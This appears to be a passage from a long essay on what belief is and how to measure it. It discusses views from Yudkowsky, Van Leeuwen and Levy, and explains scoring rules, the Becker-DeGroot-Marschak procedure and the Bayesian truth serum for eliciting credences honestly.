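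An obvious objection is that if there were no beliefs, there would be no knowledge either. Scientists might have brain states that led them to say true things, but they wouldn't know anything. Tebben finds this unacceptable, because whether he knows he is sitting at his desk shouldn't depend on the future of neuroscience. But anyone who thinks knowledge involves belief already accepts that knowledge depends on there being beliefs. If it is absurd that neuroscientists could show that Tebben doesn't know he is at his desk, it seems about as absurd that they could show he doesn't believe it. So his argument is unlikely to persuade people who aren't already willing to separate knowledge from belief.

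Tebben's proposal also weakens the knowledge norm's explanation of Moore's paradox. If people can know things they don't believe, Robin could know both that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it, and she could properly say so. Tebben might welcome this for the teacher, who could admit to her children that she doesn't believe what she has just told them. But he would need another explanation of why the remark about the rain sounds absurd. Perhaps it sounds absurd only because people with good evidence of rain nearly always believe it is raining, so a listener can't easily imagine what Robin has in mind.

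## The view that professed beliefs are a different attitude

Anyone who asserts something takes on a duty to defend it, and some people are suspiciously well prepared to do so. In a parable by the astronomer Carl Sagan, a man says he has a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. They offer to listen for its breathing, and he says it makes no sound. They suggest throwing flour into the air to show its outline, and he says at once that flour passes through it.

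Sagan used the story of a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage to warn against untestable claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who retells it in *Belief in Belief*, is more interested in what the man believes. The man can have the right excuse ready for each test only if he already knows that the test will find nothing, so he must have an accurate picture of his garage, with no dragon in it.

Suppose a man tells his visitors that there is a dragon, but expects to find none. If he is lying, his claim needs no special explanation. But he may be sincere, and hurt when they laugh. Some authors think that many religious and political beliefs are like this sincere claim, and that people never relied on them to know what to expect.

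### Anticipating, professing and cheering

Yudkowsky thinks a belief should help people predict what will happen to them. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent*, he describes someone dropping a bowling ball from a roof. If she believes that the building is about 120 metres high and that gravity accelerates the ball at 9.8 metres per second per second, she will expect to hear a crash about five seconds later, since √(2 × 120 / 9.8) ≈ 4.9, even though neither belief is about a sound. By contrast, a student who learns from his professor that the novelist Wulky Wilkinsen is a "post-utopian" knows what to write in the exam but not what to expect in the novels.

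"Belief in belief" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase for thinking that one ought to believe something. A child who starts to doubt that Santa Claus exists may still feel she is supposed to believe in him, and so try to ignore her doubts. Yudkowsky thinks the man with the dragon is in a similar state, though the man would never put it that way. He may simply avoid admitting that there is no dragon, because he would look foolish or because he likes being its discoverer.

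Dennett also suggested that scholars should study much of what we call religious belief as religious *profession*, and ask why people say these things. Yudkowsky finds this slightly too cynical, because most people who recite a creed are honest enough to say it to themselves as well. In *Professing and Cheering*, he describes a speaker who seems to fit neither of Dennett's ideas. At a panel discussion on science and religion, a pagan woman explained for about five minutes that the Earth's history began with a giant cow, which licked a god into existence. She clearly knew how this sounded to scientists and seemed proud of it, and she did not try to convince anyone. Yudkowsky concluded that she was cheering for paganism, much as a football fan holds up a banner reading "Go Blues". He is relying on his impression of her manner, and she might have described herself differently.

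People can also profess a belief to show which group they belong to, much as they wear a uniform. Yudkowsky's *Belief as Attire* uses this comparison, which he takes from the economist Robin Hanson, to explain why people feel so strongly about claims they don't rely on. People find it much easier to be passionate about their own side than about something they merely think they ought to believe. For example, the September 11 hijackers presumably saw themselves as heroes, but an American who said so in an Alabama bar would sound as if he were on their side. Americans are expected to call the hijackers cowards, and they can do so with real feeling without having considered whether the word is accurate.

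Yudkowsky calls beliefs "proper" only if they control anticipation, and thinks the others are arguably not beliefs at all. This would be too strict as a general account. Someone who believes that cruelty is wrong need not expect anything in particular, and she isn't cheering either. Yudkowsky aims his advice at apparently factual questions, so he can allow for this case, but he doesn't explain what she is doing.

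### "Believing in" as backing a project

Anna Salamon, who has run rationality workshops, once asked volunteers at a test session to write down something they believed. She had planned to discuss what each belief predicted, but people wrote "the environment", "kindness" and "respecting people". At the time she thought they didn't know what beliefs were for. In 2024 she proposed instead that believing *in* something is a useful state of its own, and that it resembles backing a project more than placing a bet.

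The difference is whether the person can affect the outcome. Someone who bets on snow tomorrow can't make it snow, so how much she would enjoy it shouldn't affect her odds. Someone who gives money to a crowdfunding appeal helps it succeed, so it makes sense for her to pick a project she wants to succeed. Salamon's example is Bob, who believes in the bakery he is opening. He is putting a great deal into it and will keep going through considerable hardship, but his credence that it will succeed may be quite low, and he won't be very surprised if it fails.

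A person can even believe in a target that she expects to miss. Salamon might treat a difficult email as a three-hour job, knowing that such emails usually take her longer, because the target helps her decide how much time to spend on each sentence. Bratman's man similarly plans on building costs of $68,000 while expecting to pay less, but he chooses his figure to be safe rather than to coordinate his efforts, as Salamon does.

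This view could give cover to people who mislead others. When the head of a small company tells her staff that it will succeed, her reason may be that she has a plan she thinks deserves their effort, or that people work harder when they hear it. Salamon's test is whether the words would still have their effect if the listeners could see why the speaker said them. Staff who learn about the plan can still join in, but they will probably stop listening if they learn that their boss made up a forecast to get more work out of them.

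One could object that believing in a bakery is just an ordinary belief that effort put into it will pay off, plus a public commitment to it. Salamon says something close to this herself, though she insists that believing in something is partly a choice. So we may not need a new attitude to explain Bob. Her proposal also does little to explain the man with the dragon, since supporting his claim can't make it true. The same is true of many religious claims, because they concern things that happened long ago.

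### Factual belief and religious credence

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen (2014) argued that psychologists and philosophers should distinguish factual belief from what he calls religious credence. He uses "credence" to mean a kind of attitude, not a degree of confidence. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, explaining the idea for the broadcaster WGBH (2014), imagines Devon, who factually believes that humans evolved from earlier primates over 100,000 years ago and religiously believes that they were created less than 10,000 years ago. These beliefs contradict each other if they are the same kind of attitude, but if they are different kinds, Devon may be no more confused than someone who knows that Sherlock Holmes never existed and also knows that he lived in Baker Street.

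In his 2023 book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, Van Leeuwen gives four marks of factual belief, which religious credence typically lacks:

| | Factual belief | Religious credence |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice** | People can't choose it | People can choose it |
| **Setting** | It guides action wherever it is relevant | It guides action mainly in religious settings |
| **Inference** | People draw on it in all their thinking, even when they imagine things | People draw few conclusions from it outside religion |
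| **Evidence** | Contrary evidence tends to remove it | It tends to survive contrary evidence |

Factual beliefs guide children even when they pretend or imagine. A child who pretends that a lump of Play-Doh is a cookie doesn't bite into it, because she still believes that it is Play-Doh. If she imagines keeping a cat on Pluto, she will suppose that it needs food, because she believes that cats do. Van Leeuwen thinks that religious credence is more like pretence than factual belief. At a Passover Seder, a family might say that God spared their firstborn sons, and elsewhere readily agree that the story is historically false. They can be entirely serious at the Seder, since a credence expresses which group someone belongs to and how she thinks she should live.

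The philosopher Neil Levy reviews some experimental support for this view in *Believing in Shmeliefs* (2024), although he disagrees with Van Leeuwen about what it shows. Christians bid more in a charity auction on Sundays than on other days. Muslims gave more to charity just after the call to prayer, and Hindus played economic games more generously near a temple. Christians are also far more likely to pray for a cancer to go into remission than for a severed leg to grow back. If people believed in God in the same way they believe in gravity, one might expect their behaviour to depend less on time and place.

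### Sally, George and the people who judge them

Westra (2023), in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, considers how people judge what others believe and compares two cases. Sally puts a marble in her basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out for a walk. When Sally comes back, she looks in the basket because she believes the marble is there. George, a supporter of the QAnon conspiracy theory, told a television interviewer in 2021 that Donald Trump was still president and was running the military. When the interviewer asked whether Trump was therefore to blame for what had happened in Afghanistan, George said no.

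If Sally had gone straight to the box, we would have concluded that we were wrong about what she believed. If George had admitted that Trump was not running the government, his friends would probably have called him disloyal, and might have shunned him. Westra thinks these reactions differ because people have two concepts of belief. They use an epistemic concept to track what others take to be true, and so predict what they will do, and a symbolic concept to show who they themselves are and to check that members of their group follow its norms.

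This is a claim about how people think about one another's beliefs, and Westra stays largely neutral on whether George has a special attitude. George could believe that Trump is president in the same way that Sally believes her marble is in the basket, while his friends treat his belief as a sign of group membership. That might be enough to explain his stubbornness, since people whose friends will punish them for changing their minds have a good reason not to do so in public.

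### "Think" and "believe"

English speakers seem to mark Westra's distinction by choosing between "think" and "believe". A common American lawn sign lists statements such as "Science is real" under the words "In this house, we believe". Westra observes that "we think" would sound much less committed. In an experiment by Larisa Heiphetz and colleagues, people read about a woman who always refuses aspirin, and chose whether to say that she "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure. When she had often tried it without success, 62% chose "thinks". When her church taught that prayer cures illness and medicine does not, 74% chose "believes".

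Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann, in *"Think" and "believe" across cultures*, found a similar pattern in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. People tended to use their language's counterpart of "believe" for gods and spirits, and of "think" for everyday matters. In Ghana, for instance, Fante speakers chose between *gyi dze* and *dwen*. The researchers got the same result in four of the five places when they kept the claim the same and changed only the person's reasons, as in the aspirin experiment, which suggests that the pattern is not due only to the difference in subject matter.

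Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, looked for other signs of the distinction in three studies with 1,843 US adults. In one story from the first study, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole money from a charity, but believes that John didn't. In one version, Adam cares most about the truth and would accept strong evidence of John's guilt. In the other, he wants to be loyal and would have trouble accepting John's guilt even if the evidence were strong.

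Participants were more likely to choose "believes" over "thinks" when a character was motivated by loyalty, faith or something similar than when he cared about the truth. They were also more likely to say that he simply believed the claim rather than gave it some probability, and that he decided *to* believe it rather than decided *whether* to. The odds of their choosing these descriptions were about 1.7 to 2.7 times as high. Participants thought both sorts of character were about equally certain, so certainty doesn't explain the difference. But most people chose these descriptions overall, so the motives only changed how often they did so.

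The second study reversed the question. Alex tells a survey company, "There is alien life on Earth," and Blaine says there is a 98% chance of it. Participants judged that Blaine was more interested in the truth and more likely to respond to contrary evidence. They drew the same conclusions about people who said "I think" and people who had decided *whether* to believe. However, the researchers had told participants that one of the two people would change their view and the other would resist, and asked which was which. This encouraged participants to find a difference in the wording that they might otherwise have ignored.

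In the third study, participants guessed whether Alex or Blaine had later done something. Some heard about an action that makes sense only if the claim is true, such as anonymously giving $1,000 to scientists who study how to protect people from aliens. Others heard about a public gesture, such as becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts. Participants were more inclined to pick Blaine for the first kind of action than for the second, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale across the three kinds of wording. But on average they picked Alex for both, probably because Alex sounded surer. So they didn't think that people who flatly declare a belief are unlikely to act on it.

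### From attributions to minds

Vesga and colleagues say that their results indirectly support the existence of two attitudes. People sort beliefs to predict one another's behaviour, and this would presumably work badly if the sorting matched nothing real. The argument is reasonable, but a distinction can be useful without matching a difference in kind. Gardeners find it useful to distinguish weeds from flowers, for example, though botanists have no such division. People who distinguish Adam's loyalty from an interest in the truth may be tracking his motives or his friendships, both of which help to predict what he will do.

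The participants might even have had only one kind of belief in mind. Perhaps they thought the loyal Adam had an ordinary belief about John, which his feelings kept him from revising in light of the evidence. Vesga and colleagues reply that many people in other studies treated loyalty as a good reason to believe something, and so don't seem to regard it as interference. But people can approve of a distortion, as most of us approve of parents who overrate their children's drawings.

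Vesga and colleagues also allow that people may place beliefs along a continuum, or sort them in several ways at once. In any case, the participants were judging fictional characters. Even if everyone distinguished two kinds of belief, we would still have to study believers to find out whether they have both.

### Levy's reply: insincerity and thin content

Levy thinks that believers have only one kind of belief, and that familiar facts about people explain nearly all the puzzling cases. For example, people don't always mean what they say. Some give partisan answers to surveys to support their side, and others give silly answers to amuse themselves. In *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, Levy cites a finding by US health officials that 4% of Americans were swallowing bleach to treat or prevent COVID-19. Leib Litman and colleagues repeated the survey with extra questions to catch insincere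 respondents, some of whom reported having already died of a heart attack. Once the researchers removed these people, and those who had swallowed cleaning products or clicked "yes" by accident, nobody was left.

Levy and his colleagues also invented a theory that the Canadian army is breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. Of the 104 people who endorsed it, 68% also said that man-made global warming is a hoax, compared with 14% of the 940 who rejected it. So a tenth of the sample made up about a third of those who said warming is a hoax. Some of these people may habitually agree with whatever they read, but that would also be a reason not to take their answers as beliefs.

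Levy thinks that many other people do believe what they say, but that their beliefs have so little content that they can't do much with them. He compares such a belief to a pirate's map that says only "30 paces from the big palm tree", which is hard to use but still a map. Most people who believe in evolution know little more than that all living things share an ancestor, and even people who have studied it at college often reason in ways that conflict with it. They do believe in evolution, but they don't see what follows from it. Similarly, a Catholic who believes that God is three persons in one may leave it to theologians to work out what this means, and there is very little she could do differently in everyday life because of it.

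Levy explains resistance to evidence as a result of trust. A woman who accepts economists' word that unemployment is low won't change her mind because a friend can't find a job, and she would be unreasonable if she did. A churchgoer who trusts her priest, or a conspiracy theorist who trusts a broadcaster, can likewise assume that the person they trust already knows about an objection they hear.

The psychologist Joseph Sommer offers a slightly different explanation, that the evidence about religion and politics is too scattered for anyone to have more than part of it. Levy agrees that this matters, but he thinks people would often need experts even if they had all the evidence. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave the correct solution to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, more than 10,000 readers wrote to deride her. They had all the information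 they needed to solve it, but they would still have done better to trust her answer.

Levy explains the Sunday auctions by saying that complicated or counterintuitive ideas don't come to mind automatically, so people act on them more when something reminds them. Even scientists fall back on unscientific intuitions when they have too much else to think about. He had argued in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* that non-religious beliefs depend on context too. Van Leeuwen's response, *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, is subtitled "The Physicist and the Playground". The choice is between comparing religious people to a physicist who slips up when she is tired but still believes her physics, and comparing them to a child on a playground who never believed that the ground was lava.

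Each philosopher accuses the other side of generalising from the wrong examples. Van Leeuwen, in *The Factual Belief Fallacy*, criticises theories of the mind that ignore people's vast background of ordinary, mostly accurate beliefs. Levy replies that it is also a fallacy to expect every belief to work like the belief that there is a beer in the fridge. Levy seems right about evolution and the Trinity. His account explains the aspirin experiment less well, because he thinks people choose between "thinks" and "believes" according to what the belief is about, and the claim about aspirin was the same in both versions. He could answer that the church's teaching about prayer adds religious content.

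### Pizzagate and shmeliefs

Levy accepts that thin content can't explain every failure to act. According to the Pizzagate conspiracy theory, senior Democrats were abusing children at a particular pizzeria in Washington, D.C. Anyone who believed this would know that the children needed rescuing. If the polls were accurate, several hundred thousand believers lived within easy driving distance, yet very few of them did anything.

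Levy thinks a central reason so few people acted on the theory is that many who professed it didn't believe it, and he cites a study that flagged 55% of professed believers as probably insincere. Insincerity alone doesn't fully explain the inaction. If 300,000 people nearby claimed to believe the theory, excluding 55% would still leave 135,000, and one would expect more than a handful of them to act even if most were afraid or busy.

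Levy thinks some of the rest have got lost in a game. Conspiracy theories are fun, and they make the player a hero. People who say that someone planned the COVID-19 pandemic have pointed out that "delta omicron" is an anagram of "media control", which looks more like wordplay than an attempt to find the truth. After playing for long enough, a person may mistake what he is imagining for something he believes. Levy calls the result a "shmelief".

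A shmelief can survive some self-examination. Suppose a man says that the COVID vaccine is part of a plan to kill people. When he asks himself whether he really believes this, he thinks about drug companies that have manipulated trials and are making large profits. He believes those things about the companies, with good reason, so he feels reassured and goes back to saying that the vaccine is part of a plan to kill people.

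Levy makes a significant concession to Van Leeuwen by agreeing that these people are imagining something and not believing it. But he denies that the state is a new kind of attitude, and he thinks it is much rarer than Van Leeuwen supposes, especially in religion. In *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes*, he claims only that content explains "many (but far from all)" of the cases in which religious people fail to act and infer as believers would. So the two differ largely over how many people are in each state.

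### A cheap chance to act

To compare their predictions, suppose a woman says that water from a certain shrine soothes burns. She burns her hand in the kitchen at work, where nobody can see her, and she has a bottle of the water in her bag. She has nothing to lose by using it, and how to use it is obvious.

If her attitude is a religious credence, Van Leeuwen should expect her to run her hand under the cold tap and leave the bottle alone, although she would gladly use the water at the shrine. Levy should expect her to use the bottle, provided that she remembers it is there and means what she says about it. Her belief is simple enough to act on, so if she didn't use the bottle, he couldn't explain that by the belief's content. Both would expect her to accept a free badge from the shrine, as many nonbelievers would, so offering her one wouldn't help to decide between the two views.

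Even in the case of the burn, Levy and Van Leeuwen could each explain away an unfavorable result. If a colleague mentions the holy water and the woman then uses it, Levy can say that she needed reminding, while Van Leeuwen can say that the colleague's remark briefly made the kitchen a religious setting. If she still ignores the bottle, Levy can say that she was insincere or had mistaken a fantasy for a belief. A fair test would therefore have to check her sincerity beforehand and remind her of the water without any religious cue, for instance by having her take her keys out of the bag that holds the bottle.

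Researchers could also use money instead of the water, as some did with people who expected the world to end on a particular day. If people who had passed the sincerity check regularly turned down easy, private chances to act, Levy would have to admit that shmeliefs are common. If they regularly took those chances, the idea of a religious credence would seem to add little to the idea of a belief that people sometimes forget.

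## How to test whether a person believes what they say

The views described so far differ on three questions that researchers can investigate: whether people report beliefs they don't have, whether their stated beliefs guide their choices, and whether a single inner state underlies both their words and their choices. Each question requires a different kind of measurement.

### Where the views make different predictions

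On every view, people can lie, so some will report beliefs they lack. On the judgement view, this should mostly stop once they have no reason to mislead anyone, because what they sincerely conclude is what they believe. Schwitzgebel expects it to continue even then. Daniel, the student who insists that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as professors, would say the same on an anonymous form. If profession is a separate attitude, people's answers should depend on whether something has reminded them of their group. If assertion is an undertaking, their answers should depend on whether anyone will hold them to what they say. Researchers can test these predictions by comparing public answers with private ones, and unpaid answers with paid ones.

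Researchers can test whether stated beliefs guide choices by asking people what they believe and then offering them a choice in which the belief matters. On the action view, a mismatch counts against the person having the belief. Defenders of the judgement view expect a match except where habit, fear or something similar interferes. Someone who merely accepts a proposition should act on it in some settings and not in others, like the lawyer who treats her client as innocent only at work. Van Leeuwen expects much the same of religious credence. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations from a single choice, so they need to observe the same person in more than one setting.

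The hardest thing to test is whether a single state underlies both what people say and what they choose. If it does, evidence that changes what they say should also change what they do. Suppose people who see strong evidence against a claim stop betting on it but keep asserting it. They might have two attitudes, or one belief and a wish to be loyal. Researchers could remove the reason for loyalty and see whether people then stop asserting it too. Schwitzgebel thinks a belief is a pattern of dispositions, so he would not need to find a single state.

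### Measuring readiness to assert

The simplest method is to ask people both in public and in private. Suppose Helen belongs to a party that opposes the mayor, and she says that crime in her town rose last year. Researchers could ask 100 members of her party whether they agree, first at a meeting and then on an anonymous form. If 80 raise their hands but only 55 tick "yes" on the form, at least 25 people have said something in public that they won't say in private. But some may tick "yes" only to be consistent with having just raised their hands. It is safer to ask a random half of the members in public and the other half in private, although this no longer shows which members would have changed their answers.

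A private answer is better evidence of sincerity than a public one, but someone may tick "yes" out of loyalty even when nobody will know. The wording matters too. "Did crime rise?" asks for a flat assertion, while "How likely is it that crime rose?" asks for a credence, which on Kaplan's view is different from a belief. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, the economist Healy recommends asking how likely it is that one person, picked at random, cooperated in an experiment, rather than what percentage of people cooperated. The answer to the first question is a single probability, whereas someone answering the second might give some probability to every possible percentage.

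Unpaid questions produce more random variation and more answers of 50% than paid ones, according to Healy and Kagel. Someone who says 50% may think the two possibilities are equally likely, or may have no idea.

### Measuring reliance

A person's choices may reveal more about their beliefs than their answers do, but choices also depend on what the person wants. Someone might buy a better lock because they think crime is rising, or just because they own an expensive bicycle.

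Researchers can also look at what Helen infers from her claim that crime rose. They could ask her to estimate how many burglaries the town had last year, then ask about the year before several pages later in the questionnaire. If she gives the same number twice, she doesn't seem to be using the claim. An advantage of this test is that she may not notice its purpose. However, as Levy would point out, people often fail to see what follows from things they do believe, and Helen may think that some other crime has gone up.

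A bet has fewer complications, because researchers can choose the prize and decide exactly what it depends on. But they learn little from one bet. If Helen pays 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if crime rose, they can conclude only that her credence is at least 0.5. Researchers therefore often ask for a credence and use a scoring rule, which bases the payment on how close the credence was to the truth.

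### The quadratic scoring rule

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known scoring rule in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Suppose Helen reports a credence of *r* that crime rose. When the police publish their figures, the researchers pay her 1 − (1 − *r*)² dollars if crime rose and 1 − *r*² dollars if it did not. Her payment is a dollar minus the square of the difference between her report and the truth, counted as 1 if crime rose and 0 if not.

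If her real credence is *p*, she expects to receive

*p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *r*²] = 1 − *p* + 2*pr* − *r*².

We can rewrite the right-hand side as

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* = *p* and otherwise reduces her payment. So she does best by reporting her real credence, and any other report costs her (*r* − *p*)² on average. For example, if Helen's credence is 0.6, her payments are as follows:

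| Helen's report | Payment if crime rose | Payment if it did not | Average payment she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75¢ | 75¢ | 75¢ |
| 0.6 | 84¢ | 64¢ | 76¢ |
| 0.7 | 91¢ | 51¢ | 75¢ |
| 0.9 | 99¢ | 19¢ | 67¢ |
| 1.0 | 100¢ | 0¢ | 60¢ |

Some rewards for accuracy encourage people to overstate their confidence. Suppose the researchers asked her for the probability *r* that crime rose, then paid her *r* dollars if it did and 1 − *r* dollars if it didn't. With a credence of 0.6, she would expect 60 cents from reporting 1 and only 52 cents from reporting 0.6, so she would do best by claiming to be certain.

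Even under the quadratic rule, honesty is best for Helen only if she cares about nothing except the money. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.6 costs her nine cents. If she would pay more than that to say something damaging about the mayor, she will still report 0.9. She might also exaggerate only a little. If each extra 0.1 she reports is worth two cents to her, she does best by reporting 0.7. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 gives her two cents' worth of satisfaction and costs her one cent, while going on to 0.8 would give her another two cents' worth and cost three more. If the researchers made all the payments ten times as large, she would report 0.61.

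If Helen still says her confidence is 0.9 when money is at stake, she may really be that confident, or the prize may be too small to change her answer. If her answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, she was probably exaggerating before, though the money may also have made her think more carefully.

### Paying in chances of a prize

The quadratic rule also works only if Helen doesn't mind risk. She can get 75 cents for certain by reporting 0.5, whereas an honest report of 0.6 pays either 84 or 64 cents, only one cent more on average. If the payments were a hundred times as large, a cautious person might well prefer the certain $75. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, regards this as a good reason to stop using the rule. The problem also affects people who are more confident. If Helen values a payment in proportion to its square root and her credence is 0.8, she does best by reporting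 about 0.74.

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, avoid this problem by offering chances of winning a fixed prize. Helen reports a credence, and a computer draws a number at random between 0 and 1. She wins if her squared error is smaller than that number. If she reports 0.9 and crime rose, her squared error is 0.01, so she has a 99% chance of winning. If crime didn't rise, it is 0.81, so she has a 19% chance. The payments in the table have become percentages. Since she can only win the prize or not win it, she should want the best overall chance of winning, however much she dislikes risk.

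In Hossain and Okui's experiments, people's reports were closer to the correct probabilities under this rule than under the quadratic one. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same result when different people used each rule. In earlier experiments by Reinhard Selten and his colleagues, however, paying people in lottery tickets didn't make them ignore risk.

### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure

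Another method replaces the formula with a list of simple choices. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published it in 1964 to measure how much something is worth to a person. Suppose a man states the lowest price he would accept for a mug, and the researchers then draw a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as his, he sells the mug for the drawn price, and otherwise he keeps it. He can't get more money by exaggerating, because his own price only determines whether he sells. If the mug is worth $4 to him and he says $6, he will keep it when the researchers draw $5, even though he would rather have the money.

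Researchers measure a credence by offering chances of a prize instead of prices. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, describes a list with 100 rows. In every row, Option A is a prize if crime rose. Option B is a 1% chance of the same prize in the first row, a 2% chance in the second, and so on up to 100%. Helen names the last row in which she would choose A over B, and the researchers pick one row at random and give her the option she chose in it.

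With a credence of 0.6, she should switch after row 60. If she says 90, she will get Option A in rows 61 to 90, although she thinks Option B gives her a better chance in all of them. With a one-dollar prize, this costs her about 4.7 cents on average, roughly half as much as the same exaggeration under the quadratic rule. So she has less reason to be honest, but she can more easily see why honesty gives her the best chance of winning. She only has to prefer the better option in each row, without combining two chances of winning into one overall chance as she does under the binarized rule.

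People don't always respond to the procedure as they should. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that sellers' stated prices tended to change with the highest price the researchers might draw, even though that maximum doesn't affect how much a seller values his mug.

### Claims that nobody can check

All these methods need a checkable fact to determine the payment. Police figures can settle a question about crime, but nobody can look up whether a churchgoer privately doubts that there is life after death. In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a method for such questions called the Bayesian truth serum. Everyone answers the question and predicts how many people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

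The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share of people who gave it to the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted. (A geometric mean is an average that multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them.) People also lose points for inaccurate predictions.

Suppose the members of a large congregation know that either 70% or 30% of them have doubts, and that the two are equally likely. A woman with doubts should treat her own doubts as evidence about the others. Her credence that 70% have doubts is therefore 0.7, and she predicts that the share of doubters is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%. By the same reasoning, a man without doubts predicts 42%.

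If 70% do have doubts and everyone answers honestly, the average prediction is about 53%. "I have doubts" is more common than predicted, so it scores ln(0.70/0.53), or about 0.28, while "I have no doubts" scores about −0.43. If only 30% have doubts, the two scores swap. The woman therefore expects to score about 0.07 on average (0.7 × 0.28 − 0.3 × 0.43) if she admits her doubts, and about −0.22 if she denies them.

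Prelec's method works because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do, so they should expect their own answer to be more popular than others predict. Prelec proved that when enough people take part, nobody can expect to gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest. But few churchgoers would work this out for themselves, so they have to trust the researchers who tell them that honesty is in their interest. A churchgoer who would be ashamed to admit her doubts may lie anyway.

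The truth serum also rewards people for saying what they think they believe, which may not be what guides their actions. Daniel is already being honest about low-paid workers, so it would give him no reason to change his answer. This is not a defect on the judgement view, but on the action view researchers would still have to observe how he treats people.

### Misreporting when honesty pays

To test whether these rules work, researchers need to know beforehand what people believe. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) therefore told participants the probability they would be asked to report. Students in Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn, learned that the computer would pick the red one with, say, a 3 in 10 chance, and then reported the probability that it had picked red. The binarized rule gave them a chance of winning $8.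 The instructions said that an accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning, and the screen showed their chances for every report they considered.

Even so, 41.5% of their reports were wrong. In another group, students read the same assurance about accuracy but saw no figures for their chances of winning, and only 21.7% of their reports were wrong. Seeing the incentives made people less truthful and pulled their reports towards 50%. One student explained that a report of 50% gave him a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked.

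This kind of caution barely reduces the chance of winning. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80%, and says so, has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% instead lowers her chance to 91% if the urn is red and raises it to 51% if it is blue, so her overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%. When Danz and colleagues removed the urns and just asked people to choose between such pairs of chances, most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

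Errors like these can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which people did sums and then said how likely they were to have come first in a group of four. Among people who hadn't seen the figures for their chances of winning, men were about 15 percentage points more confident than women who had done equally well. Among those who had seen them, the gap was only 4 points and could easily have been due to chance.

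Healy and his colleague John Kagel could not reproduce the misreporting. They had people answer in pairs and checked the messages between partners for plans to report something they didn't believe. Almost nobody made such plans. When 12 of 20 marbles were red, 97% of people answering alone under the binarized rule correctly said 60%. Some pairs experimented with the figures for their chances of winning, mostly when they had no idea what the answer was. Healy suggests that the Pittsburgh students may have misreported because they moved a slider instead of typing a number, and because the payment figures on their screens distracted them.

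Both groups of students used the slider, so it can't be the whole explanation. The figures are a more likely cause, because they changed as the students moved the slider. Danz and colleagues explained the rule to another group at the start without showing any figures, and only 24.5% of that group's reports were wrong. Healy recommends explaining the payment in the instructions and leaving it off the screen where people answer. But if people report most accurately when they can't see the incentives, the money may matter less than the assurance that honesty pays. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a study by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which elaborate payment schemes did not always produce better answers than simply asking.

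Money may still help against insincerity. The Pittsburgh students had no reason to care which urn the computer picked, so their errors came from caution or confusion. Helen, however, has a reason to exaggerate, and telling her that honesty pays may not be enough to stop her.

### Stakes outside the question

Scoring rules, like any bet, can also mislead researchers when the prize is worth more to someone if the claim is true. Helen, for instance, might need the money more if crime has risen, because her house would then lose value. Hossain and Okui cite a proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can solve this problem unless researchers know exactly how much the person values each outcome.

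Experimenters can create the same problem by accident. Suppose a man will earn $10 in a game if his partner cooperates and nothing if she doesn't. His credence that she will is 0.8, and he can earn up to $10 more for reporting it, under a quadratic rule. If he reports honestly, he gets a total of $19.60 if she cooperates and $3.60 if she doesn't. If he reports 0.5, he gets $17.50 or $7.50. That is less on average, but he may prefer it because he loses less if she doesn't cooperate. Economists call this hedging. Researchers can prevent most of it by paying for either the game or the report, chosen at random, so that he can't use one to insure the other. In the experiments that Healy reviews, people did very little hedging of this kind.

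### Questions that create beliefs

Helen may never have thought about crime figures before the researchers asked. She may then work out an answer on the spot, and they will have measured a belief she didn't have before they asked. Asking can also affect what people do next. Several experiments have used games in which each player decides how much to put into a common pot. Asking players to predict one another's contributions made them give less in one experiment and more in another. Other researchers found that asking about beliefs didn't change behaviour in the games they studied.

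Larger payments make this problem worse, because they give people more reason to look for the answer. *Robust scoring rules* (Tsakas) shows that by making the incentives small enough, researchers can get as close as they like to the beliefs people would have held without them. But small incentives do little to discourage exaggeration. With a top payment of $1, reporting 0.9 would cost Helen nine cents, and finding out the truth before she answers would raise her expected payment by 24 cents, from 76 cents to a dollar. With a top payment of $100, exaggerating would cost her $9, which might be enough to keep her honest, but she could expect to gain $24 by looking up the answer.

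## Whether survey answers report what people believe

Pollsters rarely pay people to be accurate, so respondents lose no money by giving answers that support their party. In 2010, 45% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats told the polling firm Harris Interactive that Barack Obama was born abroad. In 1988, near the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that unemployment and inflation had risen since 1980, although both had fallen. By 2000, after eight years of Bill Clinton, Republicans were giving the more negative answers. The political scientist Larry Bartels took this as evidence that partisans perceive the world differently. Others suspected that some partisans were expressing support for their party rather than reporting what they believed.

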